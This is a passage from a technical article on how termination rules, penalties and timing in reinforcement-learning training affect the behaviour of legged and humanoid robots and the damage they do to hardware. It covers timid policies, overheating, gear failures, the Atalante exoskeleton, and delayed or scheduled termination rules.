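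One condition may give the robot a reason to go slowly. An episode ends when the board's distance exceeds 1.4 metres, so a faster robot ends the episode sooner. The fastest run triggered this condition most often. Under the Farama Foundation's reasoning, leaving the permitted area is a truncation. If the learner instead treats it as a failure, the robot loses its future reward for doing the task well.

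### Recognising a timid policy

A timid policy often looks successful on the usual training charts because its episodes are long and its total reward is high. Of the three skateboarding runs, the slowest, at 0.185 metres per second, had the longest episodes and the highest reward, 352. The fastest run was almost twice as fast, at 0.359 metres per second, but its reward was lower, at 306.

It helps to plot the task reward separately from everything the robot earns by staying in the episode. With the reward from *SoloParkour*, a robot that stands still for ten seconds at 50 steps per second collects 250 from the survival bonus, while one that moves at a commanded speed of 1 metre per second and falls after three seconds collects 225. If episodes grow longer while the task reward per step stays flat, the policy is learning little beyond avoiding termination.

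A second sign is that the robot doesn't follow commands. The slowest skateboarding run averaged less than 0.2 metres per second, the lowest speed it was told to reach, although the average includes the start from rest. Averages can also hide a failure that occurs in only one situation. The version of CaT that stalled at stairs when moving sideways climbed the same stairs facing forwards in every attempt, so commanded and actual speed have to be compared for each direction and type of ground. A low violation rate doesn't show that a robot is following commands, because a robot that stands still rarely breaks a limit. On the sideways stairs, that version exceeded the torque limit only 0.3 per cent of the time.

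Caution can have causes other than the termination rule. When Zhuang and Zhao trained their humanoid on a large general collection of human movement, it would squat but would not put its hands on the floor, and its success rate at getting up fell from 94 to about 1 per cent. They attribute this to the data, in which people are nearly always standing.

Poor sensing can produce similar behaviour. Without a terrain map, Kordos and colleagues' robot held one front leg out to feel its way and made little progress on rough ground. Removing the energy penalty as well did not help, which suggests that the missing map was the cause. A designer who suspects the termination rule can retrain with one condition loosened, or with the command as a limit, and see whether the robot does what it previously avoided.

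## Dangerous states that do not end the episode

Robot simulators calculate how bodies move but usually don't model how they break. If a policy commands more torque than a joint's motor can deliver, the simulator clips the torque to the limit and continues the episode. A joint that slams into its mechanical stop stops there without damage. Gears survive any landing, and motors never get hot. A harmful movement therefore lowers the return only if the designer subtracts reward for it or ends the episode.

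*FALCON* (2025) describes a humanoid policy that carried more than 3 kilograms in each hand in the simulator MuJoCo, which clipped torque but had no thermal limits. On the real robot, the wrist motors overheated quickly, and the robot struggled to carry more than 2 kilograms in each hand.

A high success rate in simulation doesn't mean a policy is safe to run on a real robot. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) compares its own method with an earlier one that ignores limits on torque and control. Both got a simulated humanoid to its feet about equally often, but the earlier method's movements were too unstable and unsafe for the real robot.

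A simulator can also clip torque at the wrong level. Real motors deliver less torque as they spin faster, but many simulators use one fixed limit for all speeds. In *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a one-legged hopping robot to do a front flip. With fixed limits, the policy learned a flip that depended on torque the motors could not produce. When the same policy ran in simulation with realistic limits, the robot landed before it had turned all the way over.

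### How a penalty is outbid

Suppose a robot loses 100 in future reward if it falls. After a push, it has a 30 per cent chance of falling, and swinging a leg hard into its joint stop would cut that to 20 per cent. The designer subtracts 5 from the reward each time the leg hits the stop. On average, the robot loses 30 if it avoids the stop and 20 + 5 = 25 if it hits it, so the policy learns to hit the stop.

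A penalty above 10 would prevent this hit, but preventing a hit that cut the chance of a fall by 40 percentage points would take a penalty above 40. Both thresholds double if the policy improves enough that a fall reduces future reward by 200.

If hitting the stop ends the episode, the robot loses all 100 of its future reward. It then does better by avoiding the stop whenever it has any chance of staying up without it, because even with a 90 per cent chance of falling it loses only 90 on average. When a fall is certain, termination no longer deters the robot from hitting the stop, because it loses its future reward either way.

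Duburcq, Schramm and colleagues (2022) make the same argument in *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning*, about a robot that has to recover from pushes. Training maximises the return rather than the reward for a single step, so they expect a policy to disregard any reward term that makes falls more likely. They also found that rewarding the robot for standing normally between pushes was ineffective. A policy can get a higher return by bracing for the next push, which lowers its current reward but also its risk of termination.

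Kyle Morgenstein, a robotics researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, described a similar effect in a webinar on moving policies from simulation to hardware. Falling usually carries the largest penalty in humanoid training, so the robot learns to put staying upright above everything else and takes many small, stuttering steps.

Duburcq and colleagues also warn that termination can make a policy risk-averse and, unless the reward is always positive, can lead it to learn to end its own episodes. Morgenstein prefers to keep the reward positive with a survival bonus because he finds termination penalties harder to tune.

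### The Atalante exoskeleton

The study by Duburcq and colleagues gives an unusually detailed example of a termination rule that protects hardware. The robot in the study, Atalante, is a lower-limb exoskeleton that lets people with disabilities walk without crutches. It has six motors on each leg. A violent movement can injure the wearer as well as damage the machine.

The policy is an emergency fallback that keeps the standing exoskeleton upright after a push. Duburcq and colleagues trained it with PPO in simulation, using a model of one average patient. About every three seconds, a force peaking at 800 newtons pushed the pelvis in a random direction for 0.4 seconds. The policy set target speeds for the 12 motors 25 times a second. An episode lasted up to 60 seconds, or 1,500 steps. Each reward term lay between 0 and 1, so ending an episode early could never increase the return.

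An episode ended early under any of the conditions below. The paper gives no units for most of the thresholds, which are assumed here to be in metres, radians and seconds.

| Quantity | Episode ends if | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pelvis height | It is 0.3 m or less | To avoid frightening the wearer and people nearby |
| Pelvis roll | It reaches 0.4 rad (23°) to either side | Same |
| Pelvis pitch | It leaves the range from −0.25 to 0.7 rad (−14° to 40°) | Same |
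| Distance between the footprints | It is 0.02 m or less | To prevent the feet from colliding, which can hurt the patient and damage the robot |
| Speed of a joint at its mechanical stop | It is 0.6 rad/s or more | To prevent destructive impacts and injuries |
| Drift over 20 seconds | It reaches 2 m along one horizontal axis, 3 m along the other, or a quarter turn | To keep the robot within a confined space |
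| Combined joint error from the reference pose | It has stayed at 0.3 rad or more for 4 seconds | To make the robot return to its normal stance |
| Total mechanical power of the motors | It reaches 3 kW | To stay within the hardware's capability and avoid overheating |

The joint-stop condition allows contact and limits only its speed. Duburcq and colleagues considered a complete ban on contact too strict, because the policy would have to keep a wide margin from every stop, and avoiding a fall matters more. They estimated the speed threshold from experiments on real hardware and set most of the other thresholds by judging movements in simulation.

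The posture condition replaces the ineffective reward for standing normally. The robot can move far from its reference pose to recover from a push, but the episode ends if it goes four seconds without coming close to that pose, so it cannot stay braced permanently.

The power condition gives only weak protection against heat. Mechanical power is torque multiplied by speed, so a motor that holds a heavy load without moving has a mechanical power of zero, even though the current through it produces heat. The formula also sums the power of all the motors, so a braking motor offsets another that is delivering high power.

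Duburcq and colleagues then removed parts of their method to see what each contributed. When they replaced the whole reward with a constant 1 per step, training went about equally well for the first 25 million steps, then slowed and ended slightly worse. The termination rule alone therefore specified most of the behaviour.

Training converged in about 30 million steps without the termination conditions for safety and transfer to the real robot, while the full method needed up to 100 million. Duburcq and colleagues judged that the policy trained without these conditions would be dangerous on the real device, and they report no hardware trial of it. They measured how much the conditions slowed learning, but relied on expert judgement for the benefit. Their judgement is plausible because nothing else in the training ruled out a fast hit on a joint stop, but they do not report how often or how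 hard the policy would have hit one.

The slower learning also seems to conflict with the paper's claim that termination speeds up convergence by narrowing the search, but both can be true for different termination conditions. Ending an episode at a fall removes data of little use, as in *DeepMimic*. A limit on joint-stop speed or power can slow learning if the easiest recovery breaks it, because the policy then has to find a harder recovery.

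The conditions may also have weakened the final policy. In simulation, it withstood forward and backward pushes of about 190 newton seconds, enough to change the speed of a 135-kilogram body by 1.4 metres per second. In earlier simulations, another humanoid, Valkyrie, withstood 240 newton seconds. The two robots weigh about the same, but Atalante's motors have about half the torque, and the projects used different training methods. Duburcq and colleagues say that their safety constraints limit performance, but this comparison can't measure by how much. It would have been better to apply the same pushes, in the same simulator, to the policy trained without the conditions.

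In tests on several real exoskeletons with different users and dummies, the full method recovered reliably from pushes, pulls and a strong kick at the pelvis. These tests were qualitative and did not measure joint loads.

### Vibration

Jerky commands can damage a robot or shorten its life, and vibration can injure a patient over time. Duburcq and colleagues used neither termination nor a reward term to prevent vibration. They considered a smoothness reward unreliable because the other reward terms can outweigh it.

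They added two terms directly to the function that PPO minimises when it updates the policy. One grows when the policy's average action changes from one step to the next, and the other grows when two similar states lead to different actions. The designer can then set how strongly training enforces smoothness separately from how much reward the robot would lose by falling. Without these terms, the torque command at the left knee switched back and forth between extremes. Adding them made the movement smooth but still able to change quickly after a push. They slowed training slightly but did not reduce the final reward.

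### Impacts and collisions

An impact is so brief that a per-step penalty may add up to very little. In 2023, *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reported that fast gaits and kicks often broke gears in a real robot's knees. The researchers added a penalty for torque peaks above 5 newton metres, based on their size and duration. This penalty and a reward for upright posture produced policies that rarely broke the knee gears.

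Kang and colleagues used both a penalty and early termination to protect the gears of their hopper, which lands a flip on one leg. In early tests on the real robot, a landing broke the sun gear, the central gear in a planetary gearbox. They added a penalty for high loads on the gears, but noted that a policy may still overload them briefly and occasionally if this increases its long-term return. They therefore also ended the episode with a probability of 50 per cent whenever the load exceeded a critical threshold. On average, each overload then removes half of the reward still to come.

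The real hopper completed eight trials without a gear failure using a policy trained with load regularisation, whereas the gear fractured on the second trial using a policy trained without it. This supports limiting gear loads in training but does not isolate the effect of the termination condition.

Kang and colleagues also found that reducing the force on the foot doesn't always protect the gears. Two motors move the hopper's ankle through a closed linkage, which can shift more of a landing's force onto one gearbox. The robot could therefore stay within a limit on foot force and still break from an overloaded gearbox.

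*OmniXtreme* (2026) controls a G1 humanoid in highly dynamic movements and penalises hard braking at the knees, which happens when a knee absorbs the energy of a landing. For each knee, the penalty per step is 10 × ((P − 150)/500)², where P is the braking power in watts. Below 150 watts it is zero. The penalty is 2.5 at 400 watts and 10 at 650 watts, so it mainly discourages large peaks. The policy can still favour a hard landing if it prevents a fall that would reduce the total reward by much more.

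*Olaf* (Müller, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) trains a robot to copy the walk of an animated snowman and penalises sudden changes in the vertical speed of its feet, mainly to make its steps quieter. The paper caps the penalty because the simulator can produce very large speed changes during contact, which could destabilise the value estimates. All impacts above the cap receive the same penalty, so a designer who wants to prevent rare, violent impacts would need an additional rule.

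Collisions between parts of the robot are easier to define than harmful impacts, and designers handle them in several ways. In *Creating a Dynamic Quadrupedal Robotic Goalkeeper with Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) ended the episode if one of the robot's legs hit another part of its body. Müller and colleagues instead subtracted reward when Olaf's feet touched. The soccer project limited the range of each joint's actions, which reduces the risk of collision whatever the rewards are but excludes some harmless poses.

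### The landing after a fall

A rule that ends the episode at a fall can leave out the impact, which is the most damaging part. When HoloMotion-1's robot topples, for example, the episode ends before its body hits the ground, so the rewards don't train it to land gently.

*Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the rigid metal parts of commercial humanoids absorb shock poorly, and that a single broken knee or wrist can put the whole robot out of service. A person who falls may protect their head at the expense of an arm, but a robot's owner doesn't want any part to break.

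Active control during a fall can reduce the damage. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compares several ways the G1 can fall. A robot that switched its motors to zero torque and collapsed had the highest accelerations and joint forces, with several contact peaks above 400 newtons.

*SafeFall* (2025) adds protective falling without changing the walking policy. A small neural network monitors the robot and predicts when a fall is unavoidable. A second policy, trained to protect fragile parts and spread the impact, then takes over. The walking policy can still be trained with a strict rule that ends the episode at a fall, but protecting the robot depends on the network detecting the fall in time.

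### Heat

Overheating is hard to prevent with an ordinary termination condition because it takes much longer than an episode. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, studied overheating in Unitree's four-legged Go2, which shuts down when any motor reaches about 86 °C. In their thermal model, heating one motor by 1 °C takes 421 joules. Heating it from 26 °C to 86 °C within a 20-second episode would take over 1,200 watts, even if it lost no heat. The whole robot drew only 244 watts when it walked with a 5-kilogram load under an ordinary policy.

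An 86-degree limit would almost never end an episode that starts with cool motors. Ségas and colleagues calculate that an extra 10 watts of heating raises a motor's temperature by about half a degree in 20 seconds, too little for the learner to detect. But if the robot keeps walking the same way, the motor eventually settles about 20 degrees higher.

The reward penalises high predicted motor temperatures. At each step, the program averages squared torque and joint speed over roughly the last second, and a thermal model of the robot uses these averages to predict the temperature at which each motor would settle. The penalty starts at a predicted 40 °C and depends mainly on the hottest motors. It responds to a change in gait within a single stride, but the policy never receives a temperature reading.

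They then ran the real robot at 1 metre per second with the 5-kilogram load. Under the ordinary policy, it overheated after 19 minutes. Under the new policy, it walked for 174 minutes until the battery was empty, and the hottest motor stayed 14 degrees below the shutdown threshold. They ran each policy only once, but the difference is very large, and the ordinary policy had the advantage of a cooler room.

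In simulation, a simpler penalty on squared torque also achieved much of the improvement. With the same load, the hottest motor's predicted final temperature was 131 °C under the ordinary policy, 80 °C with the added torque penalty and 72 °C with the thermal reward. The thermal reward made the robot follow speed commands 18 to 19 per cent less accurately on stairs, but this was an error of only 0.02 to 0.03 metres per second, and the robot still crossed the terrain.

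Other thermal penalties have made policies timid. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026), the policy kept a robot's motors below their temperature limit while it carried a 3-kilogram load. However, the robot walked conservatively even when its motors were cool, which hindered it on steep slopes and stairs. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) attributes such behaviour to the high weight often given to temperature penalties. Its method first trains a policy to cross terrain, then trains a second policy to manage heat by adjusting the first one's actions.

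Small motors can overheat much faster. Olaf's slim neck has to support a heavy head inside a costume. Without a thermal reward, a neck motor reached 100 °C in 40 seconds, and Müller and colleagues stopped the test to prevent damage. They then gave the policy the motor temperatures and penalised it for heating a motor too quickly. The permitted heating rate falls as the temperature approaches its maximum. They use only this penalty, although a temperature limit could realistically end an episode for this robot.

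For slower motors, a designer could base termination on the predicted final temperature. The rule would then respond within a stride, but it would have to be graded or use a longer average, because a short climb can require high torque without overheating the motors. Ségas and colleagues did not test this.

### What broke on real robots

The broken gears in the soccer robot and the hopper are the clearest examples of damage from learned movements. *ASAP* (2025), which trains humanoids in agile whole-body skills, reports that motors overheated and hardware failed during data collection on real robots, and that two G1 robots were damaged to some extent. The paper attributes these problems to the stress of agile movement in general and suggests developing policies that take damage into account.

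None of these reports traces a breakage to a condition missing from the termination rule. The closest case is the battery damage in *SoloParkour*, whose termination rule had no limit on battery current. Even there, a penalty on current or a limit in the robot's electronics might have prevented the damage.

A direct test would be to train two policies that differ only in one termination condition and run both on real robots until something breaks. This would be expensive, and teams have good reason not to run a policy they expect to break their robot. The case for ending episodes in states that could damage hardware therefore rests on the calculation that rewards can outweigh penalties and on well-documented failures of overloaded parts. No one has measured how many breakages a termination rule prevents.

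### Choosing between termination and the alternatives

Termination is appropriate for events that can break the robot in a single step, if an untrained policy can usually avoid them. If it can't, the rule may prevent learning, as happened on Solo-12 when any violation ended all reward. The getting-up project had a similar problem when all the restrictions applied from the start. The robot learned the task only when a first stage of training used weaker restrictions.

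A penalty can guide the policy before the robot reaches a limit. *Agile But Safe* (2024) penalises torque above 85 per cent of its limit, joint speed above 90 per cent, and joint positions beyond 95 per cent. The main reason it gives for these margins is that the simulation may be inaccurate near the limits. The penalties give the policy useful feedback on ordinary steps, but they don't prevent the robot from exceeding a limit when doing so earns more reward than the penalty takes away.

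Morgenstein advises engineers to make every constraint soft because hard ones hinder learning. His advice works for limits that a policy breaks constantly early in training, but less well for a gear that fails after one bad landing. In that case, Kang and colleagues added termination to their existing penalty. Graded termination, as used on Solo-12, is a compromise between soft constraints and hard termination.

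Constrained optimisation usually limits an average or a total over time. This suits energy use or gradual wear better than breakage, because a policy can keep its average load low and still strip a gear in a rare hard landing.

Some limits can be built into the controller, so the policy cannot exceed them to earn more reward. For controllers that convert a position error into torque, Morgenstein sets the stiffness so that an error spanning the joint's whole range produces no more than the maximum torque. A joint with a range of 2 radians and a limit of 20 newton metres would get a stiffness of 10 newton metres per radian. This limits the motor's torque but not the load from a hard landing.

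A runtime safety stop is still necessary, because conditions can arise in use that never occurred in training. Duburcq and colleagues state that termination conditions complement runtime safety guarantees but cannot replace them. But a stop can itself damage the robot, because cutting the torque of a moving humanoid leads to the kind of collapse that produced the highest forces on the G1. A torque limit that applies only on the real robot can also make the policy fail, as the hopper's simulated flip did under realistic motor limits. Training should therefore include any limit that applies on the robot.

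### Logging peak loads

Since a simulated robot doesn't break, the designer has to measure how close a policy comes to breaking the real one. The log should record torque before and after clipping. If the controller often commands 40 newton metres from a motor limited to 20, the policy relies on clipping, even though the delivered torque never exceeds the limit.

For impacts, peak load matters more than average load. A load of 100 newton metres that lasts one millisecond averages only 5 newton metres over a 20-millisecond control step. The program should check the load at every simulator step and record the maximum. For a linkage like the hopper's ankle, it should calculate the load on each gearbox, not only the force on the foot. Simulated peaks depend on how the simulator handles contact, so they are more reliable for comparing two policies than for predicting whether a particular gear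 will fail.

Each of the other causes of damage needs its own measure. Useful measures are the speed at which a joint hits its stop, the smallest distance between body parts for self-collision, and the change in commands from step to step for vibration. For heat, the log should include each motor's squared torque, averaged over several strides, because neither a short temperature reading nor mechanical power can identify a motor that will overheat after 20 minutes. The log should also include battery current.

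During these tests, the episode should continue past the state that would have ended it in training, because otherwise the log stops before the robot hits the floor. The tests should also include pushes and difficult ground, because a policy is most likely to command a harmful movement when the robot is about to fall.

It takes many trials to show that overloads are rare. If none of n independent landings exceeds a limit, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that fewer than 1 landing in 10,000 overloads a gear therefore takes about 30,000 landings without an overload. At two steps a second each, 8,192 simulated robots make that many landings in about two seconds of simulated walking, although a useful test would run longer to cover more situations.

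The real robot should record as many of the same quantities as its sensors allow. Ségas and colleagues sampled motor temperature, torque, speed and electrical power 50 times a second and stored summary statistics every two seconds. When they put the measured torques and speeds into their thermal model, the predicted final temperature of the hottest motor was higher than in simulation, by 0.8 degrees without a load and by 4.6 degrees with a 5-kilogram load. The gap between simulation and hardware can be much wider for other quantities, as it was for limit violations by Kordos and colleagues' bounding Go2.

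## Delayed, random and scheduled termination

A termination rule can allow for mistakes and still end hopeless episodes. It can wait until the robot has been off course for some time, or end the episode at random, and both give the robot time to recover. A rule can also become stricter during training, so that an unskilled policy can make poor attempts at a movement before it has to meet the stricter limit.

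### Counting bad steps

*KungfuAthleteBot* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a single policy to make a G1 perform martial arts taken from videos and get up after a fall. At each step, the program checks whether the robot's height, orientation or joint angles are too far from the reference. If any of them is, a counter goes up by 1; otherwise, it resets to zero. During recovery, the episode ends when the counter reaches 150, which is 3 seconds at 50 steps per second.

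The program treats the robot as recovering when its shoulder height differs too much from the reference. At all other times, one bad step still ends the episode, so if the trunk tilts past its limit before the shoulders have dropped far enough to count as recovering, the episode ends mid-fall. Much of the robot's practice at getting up therefore probably comes from episodes that start on the floor. Lei and colleagues created many different starting poses for these episodes by switching off the simulated motors and letting the robot collapse.

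The trained policy got up in 0.69 seconds on average, counting only successful trials. The next fastest method took 1.57 seconds from the same starting poses. The real G1 also recovered from lying on its front, back and side and from twisted poses, then resumed the movement it had been tracking.

In the ablations, which used a five-minute tai chi sequence, every episode that started from a random fall lasted one step when the rule had no tolerance. With the 3-second tolerance, episodes lasted about 150 steps out of a possible 500. A robot that lay still would last just as long, so the policy learned nothing useful from the extra time alone.

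Recovery also required starting some episodes in the reference motion and adding rewards for matching the reference's shoulder height and body orientation. Without the height reward, episodes lasted 300 to 400 steps but the robot did not learn to recover. Without the orientation reward, training collapsed. The full method reached the maximum episode length but took about 16,000 training iterations, compared with 2,500 for a policy that only had to track the movement.

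### Ending by chance

Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stubborn*, also trained one policy to make a G1 track movements and recover from falls. Their termination rule has two thresholds, a height error of 0.25 metres and an orientation error of 90 degrees. On each step that the robot is beyond either threshold, the episode has a 0.005 probability of ending. If the robot stays beyond a threshold, the episode lasts another 200 steps (1/0.005) on average, or 4 seconds. Yang and colleagues chose this average to match the time a robot needs to get up.

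This is equivalent to graded termination with a δ of 0.005 for every violation, whatever its size. Unlike CaT, the program draws a random number to decide whether the episode ends, and resets the robot if it does. A robot that can't get up therefore doesn't spend the rest of the episode on the floor.

The reward has no term for recovery. Perfect tracking earns 3.5 per step, and each undesired contact subtracts 1. A robot lying on several parts of its body may therefore earn a negative reward, which gives it an incentive to get up. But until it can get up, ending the episode early would also increase its total reward.

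Yang and colleagues compared their rule with a fixed window that ends the episode after 200 consecutive steps beyond a threshold. They tested each policy in simulation with 40 disturbances of 5 metres per second during a dance. The robot had recovered if its tracking error fell back below a set limit within 20 seconds.

| Termination rule in training | Recovered to within 0.15 m | Recovered to within 0.25 m |
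|---|---|---|
| Probability of 0.005 per step | 90.0% | 100% |
| Fixed window of 200 steps | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| No random termination | 55.0% | 62.5% |

The last row presumably refers to ending the episode at the first violation, since Yang and colleagues separately tested a policy with no threshold-based endings. Both forms of delay raised the success rate considerably. The results don't show which form is better, because 90.0 and 97.5 per cent are 36 and 39 successes out of 40, apparently from one training run per rule.

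The policies differed more in how they recovered. With the fixed window, the robot sometimes stood still while the reference went through a difficult passage, then resumed following it. Its successful recoveries took an average of 473 steps to get back to within 0.15 metres, more than twice the length of the window. Recoveries can take longer than the window because it only requires the robot to return to the looser training thresholds. A policy can therefore have a high recovery rate even if it skips difficult passages.

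In another comparison, Yang and colleagues varied the termination probability and measured tracking but not recovery. The average body position error was 48.9 millimetres at a probability of 0.005. It was 52.5 millimetres at 0.05, which gives an average window of only 0.4 seconds. At a probability of zero, when only the time limit could end an episode, the error rose to 56.3 millimetres. That policy also tended to replace difficult passages with simpler movements that were easier to balance. Unlimited time to recover can therefore weaken the incentive to follow the reference.

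### Comparing the counter with the random rule

To compare the two rules on equal terms, suppose the random rule has a probability of 1/150 per step, which gives it an average window of 3 seconds, the same as Lei and colleagues' counter. But 28 per cent of episodes end within the first second, and 37 per cent continue beyond 3 seconds. The table shows how often the robot has time to finish an attempt to get up before the episode ends, assuming it stays beyond the threshold until then.

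| Time needed to recover | Counter of 150 steps | Probability of 1/150 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 seconds | 100% | 79% |
| 1 second | 100% | 72% |
| 2 seconds | 100% | 51% |
| 4 seconds | 0% | 26% |
| 6 seconds | 0% | 13% |

The counter suits a robot that can already get up quickly. The random rule interrupts a fifth of even the fastest recoveries, but it lets some slow ones finish. This could matter early in training, when a robot's first successful attempt may take 5 seconds. At some early checkpoints, Yang and colleagues' fixed-window policy never got up and resumed tracking. This fits the explanation, but other differences between training runs could also have caused it.

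A robot can also exploit the counter, because one good step resets it to zero. If the robot returns within the tolerances on every 150th step, it can spend more than 99 per cent of its time outside them without ending the episode. Under the random rule, each of those bad steps carries the same risk of termination, so the episode would last only about 151 steps on average. Yang and colleagues suggest that this kind of reset let their fixed-window policy skip difficult passages.

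The two rules also differ in what information the learner needs. Under the counter, the value of lying on the floor depends on how long the robot has already been there. If the robot earns 1 per step, never gets up, and γ is 0.99, that value is about 78 with 150 steps left, 10 with 10 steps left, and 1 on the last step. A value network that doesn't receive the count must give the same estimate in all three cases. With one-step targets, the estimate settles at about 60, because 1 step in 150 has no future reward. This is too low at the start of the window and too high near the end.

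Under the random rule, the correct value is also about 60 and stays the same throughout. The geometric distribution is memoryless, so a robot that has been on the floor for 10 seconds has the same expected time left as one that has just fallen. The learner can estimate this value from the robot's current state and reference alone.

Lei and colleagues do not include the count in the inputs to either the policy or the value network. Their policy still learned to recover, but neither project measured the effect of this omission. The count would be easy to add to the value network, which runs only in training and already receives information that the real robot lacks. The drawback of the random rule is noise, because an episode may end just as the robot is about to stand, producing a large negative error for actions that were working. Scaling future rewards by a fixed δ would remove this noise,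 but the robot would then stay on the floor until it got up or reached the time limit.

### Tightening the tolerance

In *A Biomechanics-Inspired Approach to Soccer Kicking for Humanoid Robots* (2024), Marew, Perera and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid 1.3 metres tall with a termination limit that tightened on a schedule. An episode ended if any monitored body part was further than the limit from its position in the reference kick. The limit shrank from 30 to 10 centimetres over a billion training steps. Marew and colleagues describe it as shrinking while the policy improves, but their formula depends only on the number of training steps, so the limit would keep tightening even if the policy had stopped improving.

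For the best reference motion, the average position error fell from 60 centimetres with no limit to 9 centimetres with a fixed limit of 30 centimetres. This is strong evidence for ending episodes that go far off course, but it doesn't show what shrinking the limit during training added. The final policy, trained with the shrinking limit and then a reward for ball speed, kicked the ball at more than 11 metres per second.

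A robot can't stay within a tight limit if the reference is physically impossible, as in Zhuang and Zhao's recording of a floating figure. Marew and colleagues therefore adjusted their reference to respect the robot's balance and torque limits before they tightened the rule.

Later work used much wider starting limits for more athletic movements. *ASAP* began with a tolerance of 1.5 metres and gradually reduced it to 0.3 metres. According to the paper, a policy learning to jump often fails early in training and then stays on the ground to avoid penalties for bad landings. The termination penalty in *ASAP* is 200, about equal to the reward for 27 steps of perfect tracking if each tracking term has a maximum of 1 before weighting.

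A jump that raises the body by half a metre shows how the schedule can help. Early in training, when the tolerance is 1.5 metres, the robot can stay on the ground throughout, so it can learn to balance and try small jumps without ending the episode. Later, when the tolerance is 0.3 metres, staying on the ground ends the episode once the reference has risen far enough, which removes the reward for not jumping. If the later tolerance applied from the start, both staying down and jumping badly would end the episode, and the two would earn similar rewards.

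The results of Lei and colleagues support this account. They trained in three stages, with joint-angle tolerances of 90, 22.5 and 30 degrees. For a sideways flip with a full turn, a policy trained only under the strict second-stage conditions got stuck at a reward of 7.8, while the three-stage policy reached 54.6. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the final stage had looser tolerances, which tend to lengthen episodes and raise the reward, but a sevenfold difference is hard to explain by that alone.

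Lei and colleagues relaxed the rule in the third stage because they had increased the random pushes and varied the robot's mass, gravity and friction. Under the second-stage limits, a push could have ended the episode before the robot responded. A strict phase late in training improves precision by concentrating practice near the reference, but it gives the policy less practice at returning from further away. If the strict phase comes last, the policy may lose some of its ability to recover. This is an inference, as Lei and colleagues did not test a version that stayed strict.

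A sudden change can also make the value estimates wrong. When the limit drops from 0.5 to 0.3 metres, an episode that used to continue at 0.4 metres from the reference now ends there. Lowering the limit in small steps gives the value network time to adjust. CaT's rising soft cap avoids abrupt changes in a similar way.

### Switching conditions on late

A schedule can also leave out a termination condition at first. In *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning*, Fahmi, Ilvonen and colleagues (2026) trained a 23.5-kilogram robot bicycle to jump onto tables, flip and ride on one wheel. An episode ends at once if a joint reaches its position or speed limit, if a motor exceeds its maximum torque, speed or power, or if the robot falls or has an unexpected collision. For most of the policies, it also ends if the wheels hit the ground too hard.

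Fahmi and colleagues delay some termination conditions. For jumping to a target, flipping, and getting up from an upside-down position, they activate the conditions after a set number of training iterations. For movements that follow a rough guide path, such as a bunny hop, they start counting iterations only once the robot can follow the path, so the delayed conditions don't take effect while the policy is still failing at the basic movement.

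The real robot jumped onto and off a 1-metre table 15 times in a row, and completed more than 20 consecutive trials of a sequence that included getting up, jumping and flipping. It got onto the table gently, riding close, pitching upwards and climbing over the edge in a snake-like movement instead of making one large leap. Fahmi and colleagues attribute this movement to penalties on torque, power and hard impacts. They did not test the termination conditions or their timing separately, so the contribution of the late start is unknown.

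Their success contrasts with the failure on Solo-12, where the policies earned no reward when any violation ended the episode. The late start may be one reason. A policy that has already learned a movement does it slightly differently each time, and some attempts stay within the limits. Those episodes last longer, so training can reinforce them. Another possible reason is that the bicycle has only five actuated joints, and most of its limits concern the hardware rather than the style of movement.

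A termination condition that starts late in training can still destroy a skill if the policy relies on violating that condition. Suppose a jump adds 20 to the return, and termination after a hard landing removes 100. Jumping then raises the expected return only if fewer than 20 per cent of landings are too hard. If half the policy's landings are too hard when the condition starts, not jumping gives a higher expected return. Penalising impacts from the start of training can prepare the policy for the change. Fahmi and colleagues use such a penalty for flips and for movements that follow a guide path.

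### Violent movements during recovery

A robot that is given 3 seconds to recover can thrash for all of that time. At 50 steps per second, the policy can send 150 commands that swing the limbs as hard as the simulated motors allow. None of the termination conditions used by Lei or Yang and their colleagues limits torque or impact, so the episode continues even if the recovery is violent.

The rewards discourage such movements only weakly. Yang and colleagues subtract 0.01 times the sum of the squared changes in the actions. If all 29 actions change by 1 on every step, the robot loses 0.29 per step, or 58 over an average window of 200 steps. Ignoring discounting, 17 steps of perfect tracking (about a third of a second) make up for that loss, so thrashing is worthwhile if it gets the robot back to its task slightly sooner. The contact penalty doesn't prevent hard impacts either because, like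 HoloMotion-1's, it doesn't depend on how far the force exceeds the threshold.

Lei and colleagues use stronger safeguards. They subtract 10 for self-collision and penalise joint positions outside the permitted range. During recovery, they also penalise horizontal movement of the body until the robot is standing. In the second stage, they add a penalty on hard braking, with the same formula that *OmniXtreme* uses for the knees. Even so, getting up in 0.69 seconds means raising the pelvis roughly 0.7 metres at an average of about 1 metre per second. They warn that an aggressive recovery increases motor wear, mechanical stress and the risk to people nearby, and say they did not aim for the shortest recovery time.

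The real robots got up, which rules out the worst kinds of thrashing. But neither project reports joint loads or impact forces during recovery, so it is unknown whether the longer window led to harmful movements. A designer could find out by recording peak loads from the moment the robot crosses the threshold until it recovers, and comparing the two rules at the same average window.

### Which conditions can wait

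Designers can delay a termination condition within an episode, so that a violation doesn't end the episode at once, or within training, so that the condition takes effect only in later iterations. They can delay conditions on tracking error and posture in both ways. The robot can correct these errors, and the experiments on recovery and tightening tolerances support giving it time to do so. The Atalante exoskeleton's rule also gave the robot 4 seconds to return to its normal posture.

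Impact is different and needs a prompt response, because a single hard landing can break a gear. An impact lasts a few milliseconds, so a delay counter that needs 150 consecutive bad steps would never reach its limit. If the termination probability were 0.005 per bad step, an impact that registers on one step would end only 1 episode in 200. The hopping robot's rule against gear overload was also random, but its probability was 50 per cent. Fast hits on a joint stop and collisions between body parts also need a prompt response.

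A torque condition that protects the gears has to act immediately, whereas one that guards against heat can act on torque averaged over a longer period.

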